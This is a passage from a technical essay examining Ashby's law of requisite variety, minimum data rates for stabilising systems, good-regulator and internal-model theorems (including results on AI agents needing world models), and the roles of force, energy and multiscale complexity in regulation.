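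L′ = 2L/2^R + 1.

| Bits a step | Next width | Long-run width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2L + 1 | Grows without limit |
| 1 | L + 1 | Grows by 1 each step |
| 2 | L/2 + 1 | 2 |
| 3 | L/4 + 1 | 4/3, or about 1.33 |
| 4 | L/8 + 1 | 8/7, or about 1.14 |
| 10 | L/512 + 1 | About 1.002 |

One bit a step fails because it only offsets the doubling, so each new disturbance adds to the uncertainty left by the earlier ones. With two bits, an initial width of 10 falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. The rate doesn't have to be a whole number of bits, since choosing among three messages carries about 1.58 bits and gives a long-run width of 3. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) points out that practical schemes usually use more than the minimum rate, but engineers can make the gap as small as they like by fitting the code to the system.

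However fast the link is, the range of x can't be narrower than 1, because the latest disturbance has already affected x before the sensor can report it. This is a numerical example of Ashby's problem with error control. If the acceptable range is narrower than 1, the designer also needs a forecast of the disturbance or a buffer against it.

But if the acceptable range is −1 to 1, the controller can succeed with four responses. It divides the range into quarters and uses the following rule.

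| Where x is | Control u |
|---|---|
| −1 to −½ | +1.5 |
| −½ to 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 to ½ | −0.5 |
| ½ to 1 | −1.5 |

If x = 0.9, doubling gives 1.8, the control brings it down to 0.3, and the disturbance leaves it somewhere between −0.2 and 0.8. The same reasoning works for every starting point in the range, so x never leaves it. After a million steps, the controller has received two million bits, but it has never needed to hold more than two at a time, because it can discard each message once it has acted.

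Sahai and Mitter give an even simpler example in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. Their system multiplies its state x by 1.5 at each step and has the same disturbances. The sensor sends one bit to indicate whether x is positive. The controller subtracts 1.5 if it is and adds 1.5 otherwise. Starting from zero, x stays between −2 and 2 forever.

These examples count against the growth claim if capacity means information. Continued success requires a continued flow of information, but the rate doesn't have to rise while the system, the disturbances and the acceptable range stay the same. A controller that gets better at its task may use information at a higher rate, but it doesn't need to in order to keep succeeding.

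### Conditions on the constant rate

The required rate can be lower if the disturbances have a known pattern. Sahai and Mitter describe a system that multiplies its state by 4 at each step, which would ordinarily require more than 2 bits a step. If the disturbance is always either +1 or −1, one bit a step is enough. That bit identifies the disturbance, and a controller given the starting state can use it to calculate each new state.

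Disturbances without a maximum size are harder to handle. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* explains that a fixed code with a fixed number of messages can't keep the cost of errors bounded against them, however high its rate, because sooner or later a disturbance takes the state far outside the range the code was designed for. Sahai and Mitter report that Nair and colleagues nevertheless extended the data-rate result to unbounded disturbances under suitable conditions. The way a message describes the state may therefore have to change with the size of the error, even if the number of bits per step does not.

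An unreliable link can be inadequate for regulation even when its Shannon capacity is infinite. Sahai and Mitter consider the system that multiplies its state by 1.5 each step, now with a link that loses half its messages at random. Each message that arrives can specify x with unlimited precision, so the controller can cancel the accumulated error completely. But during a run of losses, the squared error grows by a factor of 2.25 each step, and the run has a one-half chance of continuing. The product is 1.125, which is greater than 1, so the average squared error grows without limit. The average size of the error stays bounded, because 1.5 times one half is 0.75, which is less than 1.

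Shannon's capacity allows the receiver to wait as long as necessary for a reliable message, but an unstable system keeps moving while the controller waits. Sahai and Mitter therefore use "anytime capacity", which requires the chance that a mistake about any past message remains uncorrected to fall exponentially over time. The reliability a controller needs depends on how quickly its system magnifies errors and on how heavily large errors count.

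For nonlinear systems, staying near a point, staying inside a set and recovering from any starting position are different problems, and the sum of logarithms doesn't give the minimum data rate for all of them. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) defines a quantity that gives the minimum data rate for keeping an uncertain system inside a chosen set. That rate depends on the system's dynamics, including its uncertainty, and on the set, but not on how long the controller has already kept the system inside it.

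## Whether a robust regulator must contain a model of its world

The controller in the last worked case could discard each message once it had acted. But its four responses suited only a system whose state doubles at every step, and anyone who studied them could learn a good deal about that system. Several authors have tried to prove the more general claim that a regulator which does well enough must contain a model of what it regulates. If they are right, robustness constrains a regulator's internal structure as well as its repertoire and its supply of information. But they use "model" in quite different senses, some of them very weak.

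### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The best-known attempt to show that a regulator must contain a model is Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. At the time, designers of complex regulators, such as those for airport traffic, often began by building a model, but they saw this as one option among several.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and a fixed table gives the outcome E for each pair. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that assigns probabilities to the responses in each state, and it is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as the table allows. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator makes exactly one response in each state, so R is a function of S.

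To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives two different responses in the same state, and that they lead to different outcomes. One outcome is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator gave the response that leads to it slightly more often, and the other response less often, the probabilities of the two outcomes would become more unequal, which always lowers the entropy of the outcomes. But an optimal regulator already keeps that entropy as low as possible, so the two responses must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore drop one of them without changing any result. Doing this in every state leaves only one response per state.

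In row 3 of Ashby's five-row table, for example, β, γ and δ all give a, the outcome R wanted. A regulator that rolls a die to choose among them does as well as one that always plays γ, but it is needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and aren't models in their sense, so the "every" in their title is too strong.

The function can also give the same action for every state, as when R always plays γ against the first four rows of that table. By the theorem's definition, even this R is a model of a system with four states.

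Conant and Ashby knew that their definition of "model" was a weak point. They began with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, which is obviously a model, then moved by small steps to stranger cases such as subway maps, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They remarked that one might seem able to prove almost any claim by adjusting the definitions, but still concluded that the brain must model its environment. Their proof supports only the much more modest claim that an optimal regulator gains nothing from randomness. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result "correct but trivial".

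Conant and Ashby also considered a system whose statistics change slowly. The best function from states to responses then changes too, so the regulator needs a model that varies with time. This partly supports the idea that regulators must keep learning, but the revised function need not be larger than the old one.

### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator merely copying the system's state would count as a model of it, and that the theorem's proof assumes the regulator sees that state perfectly.

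The assumption that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly is the easier one to remove. If the regulator has only some data about the system and tries to maximise expected utility, the average value of its results, it needs only the posterior, which is the probability of each state given that data. When two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the same response is best for both, so the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also removes the assumption that the state and the response together determine the outcome.

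This still doesn't show that anything inside the regulator represents the system. A list that paired each possible reading with the right response would behave identically, without calculating any probabilities.

Wentworth's main repair adds memory. The regulator receives some data early, keeps a summary, and later receives more data that determine which decision, or "game" in his terms, it faces. The summary must hold as little information as possible while still allowing optimal play. The set of games must also be rich enough that any two different posteriors call for different play in at least one game. Under these conditions, the summary has to distinguish two sets of early data exactly when they lead to different posteriors. Merging different posteriors would make the regulator play some game badly, and separating identical ones would store more information than it needed.

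For example, suppose somebody studies the sky each evening and leaves a note for the morning about the chance of rain, which is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. If the only decision is whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile above 30 per cent, the note needs only two versions, "take it" and "leave it". If the reader might also have to decide whether to cancel a picnic, which is worthwhile above 70 per cent, the note needs a different version for each of the three chances. Dark clouds and a falling barometer can still lead to the same note if each makes the chance 90 per cent.

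A wider range of possible decisions can therefore require a better model, but only up to a point. Once the note gives the chance of rain, further decisions that depend only on rain don't require it to contain more information.

The proof also depends on limited memory, because a regulator with ample memory could store the raw readings, which would be just as useful but wouldn't be a minimal summary. It also requires perfectly optimal decisions, so it doesn't establish how much of a model a merely adequate regulator needs.

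### The internal model principle

Control engineers usually mean something more specific by an internal model. In 1976 Francis and Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems. They showed that if a controller eventually reduces the error to exactly zero, and still does so when certain parameters of the system change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

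In the simplest case, a constant draught would cool a water bath by d degrees, a heater warms it by u degrees, and the water responds so quickly that it is always d − u degrees too cold. If the heater responds only to the latest error, and u is k times that error, the bath settles at d/(1 + k) degrees too cold. If the heater responds to each error a minute later, k must be below 1 or the temperature will swing back and forth without settling, so more than half of the draught's effect always remains. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, makes the general point that error feedback alone can reduce the final error only through high gain, meaning a strong response to a small error.

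Now suppose the heater stores its setting and adds half of the latest error to it each minute. With a draught of four degrees, the heater behaves as follows.

| Minute | Heater setting | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

The shortfall halves every minute and approaches zero. Engineers call the stored setting an integrator because it adds up past errors. It is also a very simple internal model of the draught, because the draught stays constant from one minute to the next and, once the error is gone, the setting stays constant too.

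The same integrator can cancel draughts of 0.4, 4 or 40 degrees, so its structure doesn't have to grow with the number of draughts, but it does depend on their kind. If the draught gets one degree stronger every minute, this heater ends up two degrees behind and stays there. To catch up, it must also store the draught's rate of increase. For a draught that rises and falls regularly, it needs an internal oscillator with the same period. Wonham says that perfect tracking requires extra complexity in the controller, specific to the signals it has to track.

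This is consistent with the law of requisite variety because the heater's output must still range as widely as the draughts. The heater must supply four degrees of heating to cancel a four-degree draught. If it can supply only three, the bath stays one degree too cold, while the stored number keeps rising by half a degree a minute with no further effect. Two stored numbers are enough to handle the steadily strengthening draught however long it lasts, but the heating required increases without limit.

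Wonham's more abstract version uses only sets and functions and doesn't require the system to be linear. When regulation is perfect, there is no error, so the controller receives no signal and runs by itself. Its responses still match the disturbances, so its own changes must follow the same pattern as the process outside. To reach this conclusion, Wonham assumes that the whole system eventually settles into a pattern determined by the outside process, and that the controller's changing state is enough to identify that process's state.

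Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that these assumptions exclude many systems. Suppose the draught flickers and the bath may be up to a degree too warm or too cold. The heater must keep responding even when the temperature is acceptable, so it never runs by itself. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that each state of the environment eventually goes with exactly one state of the whole system. In their version of the theorem, which drops this assumption, the controller models the whole system, including itself, rather than the environment alone.

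These criticisms matter for Ashby's subject because he wanted essential variables to stay within limits and did not usually require an error of exactly zero. The principle may not apply to a body that keeps its temperature within a degree or so. Wonham says the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence, and he leaves adaptation and learning for further study.

### Models that an observer can supply

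*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem that covers regulation as keeping a system within acceptable limits. It treats the agent and its environment as deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The agent's internal state determines its action, and its sensor readings change that state. An observer chooses a "good set" of acceptable combinations of agent and environment states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

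For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states paired with it in that collection and interpret the list as the agent's belief about its environment. After the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, every environment state that is still possible is on the list for the agent's new internal state, because the pair has stayed in the collection. The beliefs therefore change as a correct reasoner's would, except that they may lose some details. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way.

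The four-response controller is an easy example if we count future disturbances as part of the environment's state. Its internal state is the last message, and each message corresponds to the belief that x is in a particular quarter of the range.

Some of these models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues use the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and holds a door open by being there. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the states it will remain in, but this belief never changes. A detective, at the other extreme, eliminates suspects as the evidence comes in, and the changes in the detective's internal state reflect real discoveries. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

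The theorem covers every successful regulator in its setting, but even a doorstop satisfies it, so it sets no useful minimum on internal complexity. The belief attributed to a regulator also depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent and what its goal is.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

The case for a substantial model is much stronger when an agent has to succeed under many conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision after somebody has changed its environment. The changes include setting a variable to a chosen value, shifting it by a fixed amount, and making several such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent knows what kind of change has occurred but can't retrain.

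They prove that if the agent decides optimally under all these changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of every variable that affects its utility. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The theorem holds for almost all tasks of this type, except finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the results but not their average.

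The reconstruction finds the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns one point for guessing correctly whether a machine is faulty, and the true chance of a fault is 30 per cent. An experimenter tells it that somebody will break the machine with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a fault is now q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes one half when q is 2/7, so an optimal agent switches its guess from "not faulty" to "faulty" there. The experimenter sees only the guesses, but can calculate from the switching point that the original chance was 30 per cent.

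The same method can uncover causes. The experimenter forces the machine to overheat, tells the agent about the intervention, and looks for the switching point again. If it has moved, overheating affects the chance of a fault, because the point would have stayed where it was if overheating were only a result of faults.

The experimenter can recover the probabilities less precisely from an agent that isn't quite optimal. If the machine-guessing agent may fall short of the best possible average by 0.1 points, it can switch anywhere between about q = 0.21 and q = 0.36, so the experimenter's estimate of the original chance could be anything from 22 to 36 per cent. Richens and Everitt call this shortfall regret and prove that, as long as it is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstructed model. They also prove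 the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

Simulations in 1,000 randomly generated environments show that the reconstruction method can work with imperfect agents. But the environments were tiny, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

The theorem requires a very demanding kind of robustness, in which the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. A system that is reliable only under ordinary changes may need a much less complete model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that affect utility. Ashby's one-move game meets this condition because R's move doesn't change D's, but a heater that runs for several minutes violates it because each setting changes the temperature the heater has to deal with next.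 Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation".

Even this demanding robustness doesn't require a model as large as the list of conditions. There are infinitely many ways to mix changes to overheating and faults, but if overheating causes faults, the causal model contains just one causal link and three probabilities: the chance of overheating, the chance of a fault when there is overheating, and the chance of a fault when there isn't.

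### Agents that can reach many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from interacting with it without explicit representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reply that some kinds of competence require a model. They keep the world fixed and vary the agent's goals.

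The agent's world has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with probabilities that never change. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and receives goals that are sequences of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

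The world model is the table of transition probabilities. If P is one of these and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that, for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.5 and an optimal agent can handle goals of depth n = 51, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to about 0.14. For an optimal agent that can handle goals of depth 201, the limit falls to 0.05. The limit is larger relative to P when events are rare. If P is 0.01 and an optimal agent can handle depth 51, the limit is about 0.02, twice P.

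The proof again depends on switching points. Suppose turning a sticky valve works 70 per cent of the time, and the agent can aim for either at most r successes in ten turns or more than r. More than r is the more likely result when r is 6, but at most r is more likely when r is 7. An optimal agent therefore switches goals between 6 and 7, which indicates that the valve works roughly seven times in ten. With a hundred turns, the switch comes between 69 and 70, which gives a more precise estimate.

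Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Suppose a high heater setting will restore the temperature in the next minute with a probability of 0.9, and a low one with a probability of 0.6. The agent should choose the high setting, but it should make the same choice if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Its choice shows which setting is better, but each probability could still be anywhere between zero and one. In general, the choices of such an agent place no informative limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. The theorem therefore supports the claim that agents able to carry out long plans need a world model, but it doesn't show that every thermostat needs one.

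Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed low. This suggests that competence on average may be enough in practice, at least in a small world that the agent can fully observe.

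That world has at most 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 20 × 5). Deeper goals require the model to represent these probabilities more precisely, but they don't add new ones. By the formula, the possible error halves when the depth increases about fourfold. A model may therefore have to improve as the agent's range of goals expands, but pursuing the same goals for longer doesn't by itself require a better one.

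Richens and colleagues show that an agent contains a model in the sense that somebody could recover the transition probabilities from what it would do under many goals. They don't show that the agent consults a separate model or uses one to plan. The goals in their proof also involve reaching states in order, whereas a regulator usually has to keep a variable within limits indefinitely. An agent with a single regulatory task might never face the range of goals that the proof needs.

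Adapting to new conditions requires more knowledge than reaching new goals does. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change together, one of which causes the other. In a fixed world, an agent that knows how likely each combination of values is can plan perfectly without knowing which variable is the cause. If somebody intervenes on one of the variables, that knowledge may no longer be enough. The 2024 theorem is therefore probably more relevant to a robust regulator, although its conditions are harder to meet. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents further theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

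### Where force and resources enter

None of these theorems requires a regulator to acquire force, energy or outside resources. In several of them, "good" means making the best use of the responses available. Conant and Ashby compare a regulator with the best one the same table allows, and the two papers on AI agents compare an agent with the best one that has the same options. Suppose a heater can supply three degrees of heating and the draught always removes four. Running the heater at full power is optimal, so the regret is zero even though the bath stays cold.

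Virgo and colleagues require the outcome to be acceptable, but they don't consider what resources the agent's actions use. Wentworth counts only the amount of information kept. The internal model principle comes closest to addressing force, because perfect regulation requires a controller whose output can match the disturbance. But the principle assumes this ability and specifies what else the controller needs. Richens and colleagues similarly assume that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, which may already require considerable physical power.

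The model can still include resources. If a heating controller makes good decisions whatever happens to its electricity supply, and meets the other conditions in Richens and Everitt's theorem, it must have learned how the supply affects the temperature. Richens and Everitt also prove that such a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other objective that depends on the same variables. The controller's model might therefore be enough to work out how to get more electricity, but whether the controller would try depends on its objective and the actions available to it.

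## Force, speed and energy

The theorems about internal models take a regulator's possible responses as given, so a heater that is too weak for its job can still count as optimal. Ashby's own theorem counts responses but does not measure their strength. A physical regulator, however, has to act strongly enough and soon enough, and it uses energy when it acts. A heater with many settings can still be too weak or too slow to keep a house warm in winter.

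### Heating a house

Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, and its owner wants to keep it at 20°C. When it is −10°C outside, the difference is 30 degrees, so the heater must supply 6 kilowatts (kW). At −30°C, it must supply 10 kW.

The owner can choose between two heaters. One has a hundred settings, in 50-watt steps up to 5 kW. The other has only two settings, off and 12 kW.

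| Outside | Heat loss at 20°C | Best result with the 5 kW heater | What the 12 kW heater does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 2 kW | 20°C | Runs a sixth of the time |
| −5°C | 5 kW | 20°C, at full power | Runs five-twelfths of the time |
| −10°C | 6 kW | 15°C | Runs half the time |
| −30°C | 10 kW | −5°C | Runs five-sixths of the time |
| −40°C | 12 kW | −15°C | Runs all the time |

The stronger heater regulates the temperature by cycling on and off. Suppose it takes 2 kilowatt-hours to warm the house by one degree, and a thermostat turns the heater on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. At −10°C outside, the house cools by a degree in about 20 minutes and warms up again in another 20. At −30°C, it cools by a degree in 12 minutes and takes about an hour to warm up again.

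Counting responses over an hour, rather than at a single moment, gives this heater more than two. If the thermostat decides every minute, the heater can produce 61 different average outputs over the hour, and there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of "on" and "off". Counted the same way, the 5 kW heater has 100⁶⁰ possible sequences, but none of them averages more than 5 kW.

By the measure used in Ashby's theorem, the weak heater can regulate the house perfectly. If the weather is always either −10°C or −30°C, the heater can keep the house at −5°C by supplying 1 kW in the milder weather and 5 kW in the colder, so the outcome has no variety. The heater fails because the owner wants 20°C, which it can't reach at any setting in either kind of weather.

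The regulator's strength determines which outcomes appear in Ashby's table. If the heater's maximum were 3 kW, it could warm the house to at most −15°C in the colder weather, and the house would never be below −10°C in the milder weather, so no single temperature would be possible in both. To keep the house at the same temperature in both, the heater needs at least 4 kW, which is 200 watts for each of the 20 degrees between the two kinds of weather.

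More power does not help if it acts in the wrong direction. When it is 30°C outside, neither heater can bring the house below 30°C, and a 100 kW heater could not either. The owner needs a different response, such as cooling.

Control authority also differs from energy use. A day at −10°C takes 144 kilowatt-hours, whether a 12 kW heater runs half the time or a 6 kW heater runs all day. The coldest night that the owner wants to be ready for determines how powerful the heater must be, and the weather over the whole winter determines how much energy it uses. Each extra degree of cold requires another 200 watts of heating power, which may be idle for most of the year. (Insulation would reduce this figure.)

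Speed can matter as much as power. Suppose it is −30°C outside and the thermostat reads the temperature only once an hour. With the heater off, the house cools by nearly five degrees between readings, so the 12 kW heater can't keep it within a degree of the target. A stronger on/off heater makes the swings worse, because a 20 kW heater warms the house by nearly five degrees in an hour, compared with about one degree for the 12 kW heater.

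If the 20 kW heater had a hundred settings, the thermostat could hold it at 10 kW, and the temperature would stay steady until the weather changed. More settings can therefore partly compensate for slow measurement, but not for a maximum output that is too low.

### Is a lack of force a lack of variety?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and it presents Ashby's law as a requirement that a system's actions be large enough. By its definition, the 5 kW heater lacks requisite variety. So does a political party that has excellent campaign material but can't afford the advertising slots its opponents buy. The paper's other examples involve time and reach. A security guard who sees an entrance only once every three minutes may give an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. A firefighter's hose may be too short to reach from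 the hydrant to the burning building.

We can describe each missing response as an addition to the repertoire, but this doesn't tell us what kind of addition would help. The party needs money, the guard needs to come round more often, and the firefighter needs a longer hose. Another example is a missile defence system that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once. If the missiles are identical, the defenders need to make the same response a thousand times in a few moments. More launchers of the kind they already have would probably help them more than a second kind of interceptor.

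The distinction between intrinsic variety (what a system can do) and effective variety (what it will actually do) is easier to fit into Ashby's theory. Suppose the owner limits the 12 kW heater to 8 kW to save fuel. The heater can then keep the house at 20°C only down to −20°C outside, and at −30°C the house settles at 10°C. Earlier decisions can also reduce effective variety. In one example from *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a military commander has more than enough troops and guns to stop an attack, but they are in the wrong place and can't move in time.

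According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ashby's law refers to effective variety. His entropy formula supports this reading, because the term H(R) measures the variety of responses the regulator actually makes, so a setting the owner has locked adds nothing to H(R).

But the formula doesn't support the claim that actions have to be large enough. If every setting of a heater became ten times as strong, and the heater used each setting as often as before, H(R) and the number of columns in Ashby's table would stay the same. A theorem that depends only on these quantities can't determine how strong the responses must be. The requirement for 10 kW at −30°C is an added premise, based on the rate at which the house loses heat. The premise is true, and more useful than the theorem to somebody buying a heater, but Ashby didn't prove it.

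One could still use "requisite variety" to mean that each row of the table contains an acceptable outcome, a condition the 5 kW heater fails at −10°C. But checking this condition means finding out what each response does, because the number of responses doesn't determine whether it holds.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also treats an increase in personal wealth as an increase in variety, since it extends what a person's systems can do. But the claim that robust regulation requires money needs a separate argument about what money can do in the situation and whether anything cheaper would work. Ashby's proof can seem to establish that claim if "variety" covers money as well as force, speed and reach.

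### Disturbances that need many parts at once

Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, makes the extra premise explicit. He points out that Ashby's law doesn't consider how a system's components must act together, and adds a requirement about the scale of the response. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, define the scale of a behaviour as the number of components engaged in it.

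Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of two people who can't cooperate. Each can move various small objects, but they can't move a couch, which requires both of them to lift at once.

If C(n) is the complexity at scale n, measured in bits, their multiscale law requires

C(n) for the system ≥ C(n) for the environment, at every n.

They also require their measure to obey a sum rule, under which the complexities at all scales add up to the total uncertainty of the components, each taken separately. Suppose a house has ten 1 kW heaters, each on half the time. Each heater taken separately has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the total is 10 bits however the owner connects them.

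| Independent switches | Heaters on each switch | Complexity | At which scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1 | 10 bits | 1 |
| Five | 2 | 5 bits | 1 and 2 |
| Two | 5 | 2 bits | 1 to 5 |
| One | 10 | 1 bit | 1 to 10 |

With ten independent switches, the heaters have 1,024 possible combinations, but all ten are on together only about one time in a thousand. If a single switch controls them all, there are two combinations, and every change involves all 10 kW. The number of bits multiplied by the number of scales is always ten. Bar-Yam (2004) states in *Multiscale complexity/entropy* that this total is the same for all systems with the same number of underlying degrees of freedom.

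The same trade-off appears in Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's example of a hierarchy of seven people. Each person's behaviour, taken separately, has 3 units of complexity. If everyone follows the leader completely, the group has 3 units at every scale from one to seven, or 21 in total. If the leader's subordinates have some autonomy, the group has more complexity at small scales and less at large ones, but the total is still 21.

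To calculate complexity at different scales, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam divide a system into smaller and smaller pieces. Each division adds the information that the two new pieces share. This leads to a short proof of the multiscale law. Suppose two rooms always get cold together, and the state of each thermostat reveals whether its room needs heat. Anyone who knows the state of one thermostat must then know something about the other, so the thermostats share at least as much information as the rooms' needs do. The thermostats don't have to be connected, since the same cold weather can turn both on.

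The trade-off concerns how the parts behave over a range of conditions. The sum rule therefore doesn't prevent ten heaters with separate switches from acting separately one day and all being turned on the next, when the night is cold. If they are often turned on together, their behaviour becomes correlated, so they have less complexity at the smallest scale and more at larger ones.

The sum rule is also partly a choice. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam included it to make their measure reflect a trade-off between scales, and they accept that the trade-off could take another form. Their results also depend on how an analyst divides the system, although the multiscale law holds for every division they allow, provided the analyst divides the environment the same way.

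Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, illustrate the trade-off with muscles and the immune system. One muscle fibre can hardly move a limb, so many fibres have to contract together, which leaves them less free to act separately. Immune cells act much more independently and can respond to microbes that differ from one tissue to another, but they can't catch a baseball. The body can do both because it has separate parts for each. Norman and Bar-Yam also argue that small, semi-autonomous military units could serve as an immune system for global civilisation, but this is an analogy and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

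The trade-off applies to a fixed set of parts. With ten more heaters, the house could have more complexity at some scales without losing any at others. This is one reason a system that faces both varied and large disturbances can need more equipment.

But even the multiscale law doesn't determine how much equipment a regulator needs. It can represent force, since a 10 kW heater counts as ten 1 kW parts that always do the same thing. But it pairs each part of the environment with the part of the system that must respond to it, so anyone applying it to the house must first specify that a night at −30°C requires ten 1 kW parts to act at once. That number again depends on how quickly the house loses heat.

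### The smallest energy cost of information

Processing information also takes energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer found a lower limit on the energy needed to erase one bit:

E ≥ k_B T ln 2.

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At 20°C, or 293 kelvin, the limit is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy can't decrease on average. Before the erasure, the memory is equally likely to be in either of two states. Afterwards it is in one known state, so its entropy is lower. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The figure assumes these equal odds and a constant temperature in the surroundings. It's an average over many erasures, and a real device can approach it only by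 working very slowly.

A regulator with limited memory has to overwrite old readings to store new ones, so a steady flow of information requires a steady supply of energy. The controller that received two million bits over a million steps could, in principle, erase them all using only about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. A thermostat that erases ten bits a second needs at least 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ watts, while the house at −30°C needs 10,000 watts of heat, more than 10²³ times as much.

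Real electronics uses far more energy per bit than Landauer's limit. Still, the limit by itself gives very little reason to think that a better-informed regulator must use a lot of energy. In the house, gathering better information might save much more energy than it uses, for example by letting the owner turn off the heat in unused rooms.

### Getting energy from patterns

Information can also help a device obtain energy. The classic example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that observes individual molecules and uses what it learns to turn heat into useful work. Physicists have resolved the apparent conflict with the second law of thermodynamics by including the energy the demon uses to process information.

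Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, study a mechanical version called an information ratchet. The ratchet moves along a tape of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and interacts with each of them once. It can change the symbol and its own internal state, and in the process it can absorb heat from its surroundings and turn some of it into work. If ⟨W⟩ is the average work per symbol, the limit for a ratchet with finitely many states is

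⟨W⟩ ≤ k_B T ln 2 (h′ − h).

Here h and h′ are the entropy rates of the incoming and outgoing tapes. A tape's entropy rate is the uncertainty about its next symbol when all the earlier ones are known. The ratchet can produce work only if the outgoing tape is more random than the incoming one.

Suppose the tape arrives as all 0s and leaves as random as coin tosses. Then h is 0 and h′ is 1, so the ratchet can produce at most 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per symbol at 20°C. If the tape arrives random and leaves as all 0s, something else has to supply at least this much energy, which is Landauer's limit again.

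Now suppose the tape alternates between 0 and 1. A ratchet without memory treats each symbol separately, so it is subject to a second limit, which uses the uncertainty of a single symbol instead of the entropy rate. Half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, so that uncertainty is already at its maximum of 1 bit, and the ratchet can't produce any work on average. But each symbol determines the next, so the entropy rate is 0, and the general limit allows a ratchet with memory to produce work.

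To get the most work from the tape, the ratchet's memory must match that of the process that produced the tape. Boyd and colleagues summarise this as "memory leverages memory" and present it as a variation on Ashby's law. If the incoming symbols are independent of one another, no finite ratchet with memory can extract more work than the best one without memory.

Boyd and colleagues also found that even the best finite ratchets fall short of the limit. A series of ratchets, each designed to work on the tape left by the one before, can approach the limit as the number of ratchets grows. A ratchet with infinitely many states can exceed it, because it can use up order in its own memory as an extra source of work. These results assume a ratchet that processes the symbols one at a time, in contact with surroundings at a single temperature.

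Boyd and colleagues apply requisite variety to collecting energy, whereas Ashby applied it to keeping an outcome steady. They use the term for the states of the environment that an organism can detect, reach and control, so they locate the variety outside the organism. They also show that recognising patterns can yield energy as well as use it, but the amount per symbol is tiny. At 20°C, a perfect ratchet would have to process about 3.6 × 10²⁴ symbols a second to produce 10 kW.

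### The price of precision in a cell

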